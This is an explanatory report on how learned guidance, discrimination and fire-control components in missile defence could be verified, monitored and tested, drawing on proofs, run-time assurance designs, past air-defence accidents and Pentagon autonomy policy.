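Many verifiers model arithmetic as exact, but a flight computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit may change from one machine to another. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof can be correct even if the property being checked is wrong. For example, Katz and colleagues checked whether networks would never give "clear of conflict" the worst score of any advisory when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated this property, but the developers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour whatever they advised a moment earlier.

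For discrimination, engineers would like to prove that the model recognises every warhead, but nobody can define the set of all radar records that a warhead might produce. They can prove a narrower property, that small changes to one correctly labelled record do not change its label. Even this is difficult. In the competition report, one picture classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels in 255 was right on 84% of ordinary test pictures, and the verifier could certify 66%. For a similar network trained to withstand 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. The reflectors in the simulated radar attacks by Lemeire and colleagues may change a record by more than the small amount covered by such a proof, so it would not rule out those attacks.

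A proof holds only for the inputs it covers. A proof limited to plausible distances would not have covered the flights in which the learned interceptor drone turned away, probably because of an implausible distance estimate. A simple onboard check can detect a value outside the permitted limits, but not a plausible value that is false, such as the position of a bird that the camera software has mistaken for the target.

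A closed-loop proof also relies on a model of flight. In the quadrotor benchmark, verifiers check that a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity, meets the conditions for stability. But these proofs represent the quadrotor with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so they establish stability only for the approximation. A proof about the interceptor drone would likewise have included the turning error in its simulator.

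### Stability proofs for autopilots

Engineers support conventional missile autopilots with a mathematical argument that they are stable. They replace the true equations of flight with linear ones that hold near a particular speed, altitude and angle, and show that disturbances die away. They also compute the gain margin, the factor by which the controller's response could be multiplied before its corrections caused growing oscillations.

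Gaudet argues that this proof is weaker than it looks for an interceptor at hypersonic speed, because an autopilot can pass the linear check and still be unstable under the real, nonlinear aerodynamics. These may also differ from the simulated aerodynamics, partly because heat deforms the airframe. A larger margin would allow for some of this difference but make the interceptor less agile. The conventional design therefore needs extensive Monte Carlo simulation before it flies, and the learned designs can go through the same simulation.

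The argument makes the conventional proof less convincing but does not provide a proof for the fully learned controller. Gaudet cites recent work on certifying the stability of a learned policy but does not apply it. The linear check still catches gross errors, and an engineer can repeat it at hundreds of flight conditions in minutes.

Gaudet's more practical suggestion applies to the design in which a learned policy only adjusts the gains of a conventional autopilot. If the software limits those adjustments so that every combination of gains the policy can choose passes the linear check, certification could proceed much as it does now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain margin is 2 and the fins might prove 40% more effective than predicted. A policy that can raise the gain by 20% could bring the total to 1.2 × 1.4, or 1.68, which is within the margin, but one that can raise it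 by 50% could reach 2.1, which exceeds it.

Gaudet proposes this limit but did not test it. The tested version had no limit chosen to preserve a margin and already hit less often than the fully learned controller, so adding a limit might remove part of its remaining advantage. A controller that passes the check at each fixed setting can also become unstable while the gains are changing, a familiar problem in control engineering, so the limit would probably have to restrict how fast the policy can change them.

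### Guarantees against a worst-case evader

Some conventional guidance laws come with a stronger guarantee. Their designers treat the engagement as a differential game, in which the interceptor chooses its accelerations to minimise the miss distance and the target chooses its own to maximise it. The solution is the interceptor's best strategy against a target that manoeuvres as well as the model allows.

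The simplest version assumes that both can change acceleration instantly and that the interceptor knows exactly what the target is doing. Let z be the distance by which they would miss if neither turned again, t the time left, and a_M and a_T the greatest sideways accelerations of the interceptor and the target. The interceptor can force a hit if

z ≤ ½ × (a_M − a_T) × t².

An interceptor that can pull 20 g against a target limited to 4 g can correct a miss of up to 78 metres with one second left, but only 78 centimetres with a tenth of a second left. The guarantee covers every manoeuvre within 4 g, including weaves that no tester would have thought of, which no number of random simulations can do. It does not hold if the target can turn at 25 g.

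Mudrik and Oshman (2026), in *Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance*, discuss a more realistic law that allows for the delay before each vehicle responds. Its derivation still assumes small angles, constant known speeds, and known response times and acceleration limits. The law guarantees a direct hit only when the interceptor has perfect information. Mudrik and Oshman write that its performance "severely degrades" with noisy measurements and that hit-to-kill cannot then be achieved. American hit-to-kill interceptors strike most of their test targets, so this must mean that no such law guarantees a hit under noise.

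A short delay in detecting a manoeuvre is enough to invalidate the guarantee. If a target turning at 4 g reverses its turn a tenth of a second before impact and the interceptor does not detect the change, the target ends up 39 cm from its predicted position, which exceeds Gaudet's 25 cm limit for a hit.

Mudrik and Oshman's remedy is to maximise the chance of a kill instead of minimising the miss distance, weighing all the states the target might be in. They report large gains in simulation, including against targets the interceptor was not designed for. But their example assumes an explosive warhead that kills half the time at 12.5 metres and 84% of the time at 10, whereas a hit-to-kill vehicle must strike the target. Their result is also a probability estimated by simulation, like the evidence for a learned policy. A developer who replaces a guidance law derived from game theory with a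 learned one gives up a useful formula for when a hit is still possible, and a guarantee that real sensors had already weakened.

### Monitor, switching rule and fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use the case to introduce run-time assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The pilot was the "primary controller", a role that a learned policy could also fill.

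The usual design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025): an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers must work out the switching rule for each system. The monitor must switch early enough for the safe controller to succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed but is no longer safe because braking cannot stop it in time.

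For a car at speed v with braking deceleration b and a monitor that checks every Δt seconds, the rule is to brake when the distance to the wall falls to

v² ÷ (2b) + v × Δt.

At 30 metres a second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, the vehicle needs 78 metres to stop, which includes 75 metres of braking and 3 metres travelled between checks. The guarantee holds whatever the learned driver does, so engineers need not repeat the proof when they retrain the driver. It depends on the brakes and the distance sensor working as modelled.

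The fallback can be much simpler than the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, since the fallback has to keep the system safe but need not finish its job. A weak fallback still limits the learned controller, which may operate only in the region where the fallback is certain to recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, widen that region for mobile robots by keeping several fallbacks and choosing among them as conditions change. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends a fallback with different algorithms or sensors, because copies of a learned model share its faults.

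### A fallback seconds from impact

Run-time assurance normally keeps a system away from bad states indefinitely, whereas an interceptor has to reach one particular state at one particular moment. A car can stop and an F-16 can climb to avoid danger, but an interceptor four seconds from a warhead has no comparable fallback, because it will miss if it stops steering.

A monitor can still stop the learned controller from commanding a turn that would break the airframe or from steering towards a friendly aircraft, and engineers may be able to prove that these limits hold. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work on run-time assurance has mostly protected the vehicle, without addressing whether it completes its mission. That protection is not enough for an interceptor, whose only purpose is to complete its mission.

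The obvious fallback for steering is the conventional autopilot, which is simpler and better understood. In Gaudet's simulations, however, it missed more often than the learned controller, and with the largest aerodynamic errors it exceeded the airframe's load limit in 3.4% of flights, against 0.8% for the learned controller. Switching helps only if the conventional autopilot is more likely to hit from the interceptor's present state. Suppose the learned controller hits 95% of the time overall and the monitor raises an alarm in 10% of flights, in which the learned controller would have hit 60% of the time. Switching raises the overall hit rate to 97% if the conventional autopilot would hit in 80% of those flights, but lowers it to 94% if the autopilot would hit in only 50%, perhaps because the same violent manoeuvre defeats both.

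The switch must also come early, because an interceptor that can turn at 20 g can shift its path by at most 98 metres in the last second, one metre in the last tenth of a second and 25 cm in the last twentieth. The game formula could trigger the switch to the game-derived law while a hit can still be guaranteed. But the monitor would compute z from the same noisy seeker as the learned controller, so a false track would cause errors in both.

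When the interceptor is chasing the wrong object, the right fallback may be to turn away or destroy itself. This protects an airliner but lets a warhead through if the object was one after all. Against a real threat, a better fallback may be a second interceptor that uses different software and arrives late enough to use what the first one revealed. Planners must provide the time and spare interceptors for this before the first launch.

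### The decision to launch

Before launch, the natural default is to hold fire and ask a person. A monitor could let a learned fire-control model recommend any shot but release an interceptor only if the target also meets written rules on speed, height and heading, like those an Aegis crew sets. Engineers can test such rules thoroughly, and a malfunctioning model could not fire outside them. But an opponent who learns the rules can try to stay outside them, for example by flying an attack drone along an airliner's route.

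Holding fire avoids shooting down an airliner by mistake, but it can kill people on the ground if the attack is real, as the deaths at Tower 22 showed. The option to fire also expires once no available interceptor can reach the target. An officer may have time to review a doubtful track while a warhead coasts through space, but a defence that must hit a missile while its engine burns has so little time that pausing for review could let the missile through. The monitor therefore needs a deadline for each target, and commanders must decide beforehand what it should do when that deadline passes.

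One advantage of fire control over steering is that software can evaluate a complete plan before anyone acts on it. A monitor could compute the expected damage under the learned model's schedule and under a simple conventional one, and choose the schedule with the lower figure. It could also reject a schedule that leaves too few interceptors for a second wave, much as the driving framework checks whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to finish the journey. The chosen plan would never be worse than the conventional one by the monitor's estimate. But both estimates would use the same assumed hit rates, so the monitor would not catch a plan that relies on a weapon whose assumed hit rate is too high.

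## Accidents and combat use of automated air and missile defence

Before launch, the usual fallback is a person who can refuse to fire. Patriot and Aegis crews have worked this way for decades, and official inquiries have reconstructed several disasters in which both the crew and the automation failed. These accidents show how crews handle a machine's output when they have a minute or less to act on it, in conditions nobody had tested. They cannot show how often a learned component would make mistakes, because none of these systems used a learned model.

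### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Admiral Fogarty's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a sailor at a console reported that it was descending.

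An earlier error had made the crew more likely to believe him. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radio challenge with a code, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Airbus was sending a civilian code, and the ship's main radar system recorded only that code. But one console picked up a single military reply, of a kind that intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airport, which the Iranian air force also used, and the setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the reply may well have come from a military plane on the ground. People in the control room then began passing on the report that the contact was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the identification.

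The captain first heard of a possible air threat about four minutes before he fired. He chose not to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and had less than a minute for his final decision. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. His air-warfare officer could have read the true altitude on the console in front of him, but said he had "reacted to people" he thought reliable. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not fit.

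Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General Crist of Central Command thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crowe recommended a better display, but if he was right about the report, such a display would probably not have saved the airliner.

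The Navy's tests had not put crews under this kind of pressure. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), published three weeks after the shoot-down, reviewed operational tests of Aegis, including tests on cruisers of the same class. Before each jamming event, aircraft dropped radar-reflecting chaff and left the area, so the crew knew when and where to look. Crews also received intelligence notices, and other notices gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours. Crews who expected a target drone had little reason to consider whether a contact was an airliner. GAO concluded that the lack of stress had biased the results in favour of Aegis.

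Crowe noted that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. A learned classifier would do that job, and it might have helped here, because the crew reached the wrong conclusion from correct sensor data. But it could also have reinforced the crew's mistake if it gave great weight to the stray military reply. To find out which is more likely, testers would have to send harmless aircraft past a crew that is busy with another fight and has had no warning.

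### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time. The computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth counted, and the loss grew for as long as the computer ran.

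After detecting a missile, Patriot predicts where it will appear next and ignores everything outside a small region around that point, called the range gate. The clock error moved the range gate away from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
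| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the missile would be outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Patriot's designers had expected it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in each place, but in the Gulf, batteries stayed where they were and ran for days. On 11 February the project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift is proportional to running time, and Patriot stops tracking when it reaches 50%, so the limit was 20 hours unless the computer was restarted, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. Army officials did not work out this limit because they assumed that nobody ran the system for so long. They wrote a software correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached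 Dhahran the day after the attack.

Human supervision gave no protection against the Patriot fault, because a crew can veto only the shots that a system proposes. A discrimination model that rated a warhead as debris would also fail without alerting the crew. The learned interceptor drone that van Hamersveld and colleagues flew had a fault similar to Patriot's, since one of its inputs was an elapsed time that grew beyond anything in training. Developers can look for such faults simply by leaving the software running for far longer than its expected use, as the Army did with Patriot after the war.

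The Israeli data existed because Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their batteries. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Programmers also changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict. If a learned model were updated at that pace, nobody could later reproduce what it had done without a record of each version and its inputs.

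### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

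On 22 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the computer's criteria were generic and should have been much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working. The battery was in "autonomous mode", but this term described its communications, and the soldiers still decided whether to fire. They had about a minute to do so, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

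American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The crew supervising the computer had therefore done what the Army trained it to do. A more careful crew or a different rule about when to wait might have helped.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how they had done so or why the batteries had misidentified the jet. Agreement between two batteries is weak confirmation of a target's identity if both apply the same rules to similar radar data. Two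 copies of a learned model would have the same problem.

Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Those two aircraft and the nine missiles made eleven targets, of which 18% were friendly. The second rate matters more to an officer deciding whether to trust the computer's classification. It is so much higher than the first because real threats were rare compared with friendly flights. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, when real threats would be much more common.

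The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating method as "largely automatic" and recommended more control by operators. The military version of IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Crews had also lost practice in watching the wider air picture because the Army had trained them mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

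### The Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

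Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier group with drones and cruise missiles that night. The Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's system showed the two jets as "unknown", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently and that the watch team did not know it was not working. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land. Even so, investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025).

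Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered the ship to stop firing, but did not do so for almost five minutes. That was too late to prevent the second launch, which came about a minute after the first. Investigators called the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". Reviewers of the Vincennes case had approved that ship's captain's decision, although both captains had acted on a false tactical picture. The later inquiry gave more weight to the chances the captain and others had had to discover the faults.

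The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, so its checks before deployment had repeatedly missed the fault. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting this and other deficiencies in Aegis. The Gettysburg's crew had also had little practice with the ships and aircraft around it, because the cruiser had operated with its carrier group for only seven of the 45 days before the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", meaning people who challenge a bad decision firmly enough to stop it.

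Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed version in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that one operator had received a valid friendly reply from the jet. Another had reportedly recognised its radar and pressed a button to report it, but the message stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier reportedly announced over the radio that the jet was friendly. Eyer wrote before the Navy published its findings and did not name his sources, so these details remain unconfirmed.

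The fault mattered because an aircraft's silence is strong evidence that it is hostile only if the IFF works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly aircraft answer 99% of challenges and hostile ones never answer. Silence is then 100 times more likely from a hostile aircraft. If the crew had put the odds that a contact was hostile at 1 to 20, silence would raise them to 5 to 1. If a fault blocks half of the friendly replies, silence raises the odds only to about 1 to 10. A crew unaware of the fault will be far too confident that the contact is hostile. A learned classifier trained only on records from working equipment will make the same error unless it also receives the equipment's condition as an input.

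### What a human veto can stop

People approved the mistaken shots from the Vincennes and the Gettysburg and the one at the Tornado, so requiring human approval does not by itself prevent such mistakes. The person also needs time to check and a source of information other than the claim being checked. The officer on the Vincennes had such a source, an altitude reading he could easily have checked, but it did not help because he trusted his colleagues.

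An officer with a veto can approve a wrong shot or reject a right one, and testers should measure how often each happens. Suppose a fire-control model recommends 1,000 shots, ten of them at friendly aircraft. An officer who rejects 90% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the right ones prevents nine friendly-fire shots but also blocks about ten shots at real threats. That tradeoff may be worthwhile against small drones but unacceptable against nuclear warheads. An officer who approves everything prevents no mistakes, even though the records show human approval for each shot.

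Crews have less time for each decision as attacks grow and crews get smaller. If ten missiles need decisions within a minute, a crew of 12 has 72 person-seconds for each missile, and the crew of two that Wald proposed has 12. Real crews divide the work less neatly, but two people could not make the same checks unless software made most of them. An overloaded crew would let threats through if the system needed consent to fire, and might fail to stop it from shooting down friendly aircraft if it fired unless someone objected. Golden Dome's adjustable automation would reduce human involvement as a fight speeds up, so people would have the least influence when the system is likely to make the most wrong recommendations.

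Supervisors of reliable automation also get little practice at overruling it. If a model makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations and a crew sees 20 a week, the crew will meet about one mistake a year. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, John Hawley drew on more than 35 years of work with Patriot to warn that the role left to humans in an automated system is hard to prepare for and hard to perform. Trainers could insert false recommendations into exercises without warning and count how many the crew rejects. As in missile tests, a crew would need to catch 29 in a row to support a claim that it catches 90% of them.

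### Combat in 2025 and the war in Ukraine

American missile defences saw far more combat in 2024 and 2025 than in a normal year. DOT&E reports that Aegis destroyers engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel in both fiscal years, and that THAAD "demonstrated capability" against Iranian and Houthi missiles while helping to defend Israel. It also concluded that Patriot "showed some capability" against the salvo Iran fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

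These phrases show that the systems worked at least some of the time against real missiles fired at times the opponent chose, but they do not give a success rate. DOT&E's public assessment gives no count of missiles, interceptors or misses, and "some capability" could describe a hit rate of 40% or 90%. DOT&E lacks the Army's performance data for Ukraine, and its assessment confirms only that Patriot has taken part in the defence against Russian threats there.

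The Missile Defense Agency has analysed the recent fighting extensively, and DOT&E calls the work "highly valuable" for improving software and tactics and for choosing features to add to the test programme. Combat is useful for this because it produces conditions that nobody scripted, as the Israeli recordings showed in 1991. The public assessment does not attribute any success or failure to a learned component, so it is evidence only about the defences as a whole.

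### Why kill counts are hard to use

Patriot's combat record in 2003 was nearly perfect, but nine engagements are too few to fix its success rate precisely. The Defense Science Board called eight of the engagements successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth was a probable success. If all nine succeeded, the success rate was at least 72%, with 95% confidence. If the ninth was a miss, that bound falls to 57%. The Board counted engagements, not interceptors, so its result does not give the hit rate of a single interceptor. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, unlike the Scuds of 1991.

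The result also depends on which threats are counted. Patriot's nine were the missiles that threatened defended areas, which is a sensible way to judge whether the defence did its job but differs from counting every missile launched. Commanders may also hold fire at distant or awkward targets, leaving the easier shots in the record. When several units fire at the same drone, each may report a kill, so adding their reports can give more kills than drones. Counting wreckage avoids that error but misses drones that fell into the sea.

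Secrecy limits which events outsiders can study. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 shot down in 2003. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the report it released on the Gettysburg. Friendly fire tends to produce an inquiry, but a defence that fires three interceptors at a decoy and stops the warhead with a fourth may be recorded only as a success.

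### Interceptor drones with learned guidance

Of the systems already in use, small interceptor drones in Ukraine are probably the closest to a learned interceptor. They chase propeller-driven attack drones, and some makers offer software that recognises the target in a camera image and steers the final approach. Van Hamersveld and colleagues attempted roughly the same task in their flight tests.

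The success rate a maker reports for an interceptor drone depends heavily on where the count begins. Suppose crews launch 100 interceptors, 60 get close enough to see a target, the software locks on in 45 cases, and 30 hit. The maker could truthfully report a 67% success rate after lock-on, while an air defence commander who had to buy and launch all 100 would get 30%. Neither figure shows how much the learned guidance contributed, because a skilled pilot might have hit many of the same targets by hand. An independent count would need a record of every launch, the software version, when the pilot handed over control, and confirmation of each hit from someone other than the maker.

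These drones are cheap enough to test in a randomised trial. Crews could switch the learned guidance on or off at random before otherwise similar launches. If it raised the hit rate from 50% to 65%, about 170 launches of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. No hit-to-kill programme could afford 340 launches for one comparison. The result would apply only to the kinds of target engaged in the trial, and Russia could change their speed, height or appearance the following month. It would also be poor evidence of how well learned guidance would work on a kill vehicle in space.

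## Rules in force and who checks compliance

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests, room for human judgment and, for some weapons, the approval of senior officials, but it sets no maximum error rate for a learned interceptor. Its effect depends heavily on who checks that developers have met these requirements, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut the civilian staff of its independent test office by more than half.

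### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to any weapon that selects or engages targets with some autonomy, whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or trained a model.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define that phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. In missile defence, an officer who approves every shot exercises human judgment, and arguably so does one who switches on a fully automatic mode before an attack.

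Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That standard is demanding for the midcourse system, which has shown that it can stop only a few missiles with simple countermeasures. The weapon must also finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from the operator, though there is no time to request input when an interceptor is a second from impact.

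The directive's definition of failure includes being fooled by decoys or jamming, but the text uses "minimizing" failures more narrowly, to mean reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against something the commander did not mean to attack, such as an airliner. A discrimination model that misses a real warhead causes no unintended engagement, so the main protection against that error is the general requirement that the weapon work as expected.

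A weapon that uses AI must pass tests showing that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements mention only balloon decoys, a model could pass and still fail against anything else. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. After the first operational test, developers must test any change to make sure it has not weakened a critical safety feature, and DOT&E decides how much testing each change needs. This could become a large and permanent workload if developers retrain a model every few months.

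These testing rules apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes, and whether or not DOT&E oversees it.

### Senior review and the defence of a whole country

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the arrangements for human control, the risk to anything that is not a target, the test plans or results, and a legal review.

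Most existing missile defences avoid this review through one of two exemptions. The first covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Their software may still find and track targets, rank the selected ones, time the shots and steer the interceptor. The second covers weapons that choose their own targets under an operator's supervision, if they provide "local defense" of bases, crewed vehicles or crewed ships against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defence (saturation attacks).

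Applied to learned components, the definitions lead to roughly these results.

| What the learned component does | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Steers an interceptor to a target that an officer chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Picks the warhead from the objects released by a missile that an officer chose to engage | Semi-autonomous, if those objects count as a specific target group | Probably not |
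| Recommends shots that an officer must approve, with no more automatic mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fires unless an officer stops it, to protect a ship or a base | Operator-supervised | No |
| Fires unless an officer stops it, to protect the whole United States | Operator-supervised | Probably yes |
| Fires too fast for anyone to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

Under the directive, the need for senior review depends on who selected the target, not on how difficult the software's task is. Learned guidance and discrimination could therefore enter service without that review, even though a person would have no chance to correct either in the last seconds before intercept.

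Golden Dome's fire control is harder to exempt. General Guetlein has said that operators will be able to set its automation anywhere from none to full. The semi-autonomous exemption covers only systems that have no autonomous mode, so keeping the automation low in peacetime would not qualify it.

The exemption for local defence fits an Aegis cruiser protecting itself or a Patriot battery beside an air base. It also allows networked defence, in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base it protects. On an ordinary reading, it does not cover defence of a continent, because the policy text says "local" and refers to "installations with personnel", a phrase that does not naturally describe a city such as Boston. An orbital interceptor would also have to attack a missile while its engine was still burning, possibly before anyone knew which city or base the missile was heading for. Officials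 could still argue that the homeland is a large network of defended bases, and the directive's flow chart gives that argument slight support because its summary of the exemption omits the word "local". The planned defence of Guam, a small island with large bases, comes much closer to fitting the exemption.

A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if the operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but against a missile whose engine is still burning, the operator might have only a few seconds to object.

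Pentagon guidance is supposed to make officials document any finding that a weapon is exempt. The public record shows neither such a finding nor a senior approval for Golden Dome. Just Security points to a more general problem with the policy, which classifies individual weapons even though autonomy may come to lie in the network that connects them. An interceptor that accepts a target from shared software looks semi-autonomous on its own, but it would meet that definition only if a person, not the software, had selected the target.

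### Changes ordered in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No new version seems to have been made public, so the 2023 text would still be in force.

The memorandum is mainly an instruction to adopt AI faster, but parts of it could make testing stricter. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is broader than the directive's test of robustness against design requirements, and closer to what missile defence needs when the opponent chooses the decoys. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can materially change a military AI system without federal knowledge and approval, which should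 prevent contractors from quietly retraining models already in service. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, but the memorandum itself contains no error rates.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene and a fail-safe that returns them to manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

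Those records would have helped investigators of the 1991 Patriot failure, since the batteries had no built-in recorder. But for a learned model, a record of the "logic" behind a choice may contain only a list of inputs, the version of the weights and a score. Engineers could use it to reproduce a mistake, but they might not learn why the model made it.

### Guidance for testing learned components

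The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". Its reasons include that outputs can be unpredictable, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. The models are also opaque and have very large numbers of parameters, and developers change them often. Testers therefore struggle to generalise from the tests they have run to untested conditions.

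Suppose a fire-control model takes 20 inputs and testers want to try five values of each. That gives 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion, and a simulator running a thousand engagements a second would need about 3,000 years to test them all. With a hand-written rule, an engineer can read the thresholds and test just above and below each one, but a trained network has no list of thresholds to read. The guidebook therefore excludes software that follows human-written procedures, which it calls "just software", so the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis fall outside its scope.

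The guidebook's main advice is to involve testers from the start of development, while there is still time to change the training data or the design. It also recommends formal methods, such as mathematical proof, to supplement physical tests. Requirements should be testable in practice as well as in principle. "The model shall recognise every warhead" would fail that standard, but a required success rate against a stated range of decoys could pass it if there is funding for enough trials. Testers should also help decide how the military will use the system, because a model that is safe when it only gives advice may not be safe when it fires by itself.

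The guidebook's advice is sensible, but it is written for government test teams and sets no pass mark. This first edition also leaves fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, safety engineering, and the accreditation of data and models to later editions. Gaudet, van Hamersveld and colleagues, and Palmas all used reinforcement learning for their guidance and fire-control policies. The guidebook is therefore most useful for discrimination models, whose outputs testers can check against a labelled record.

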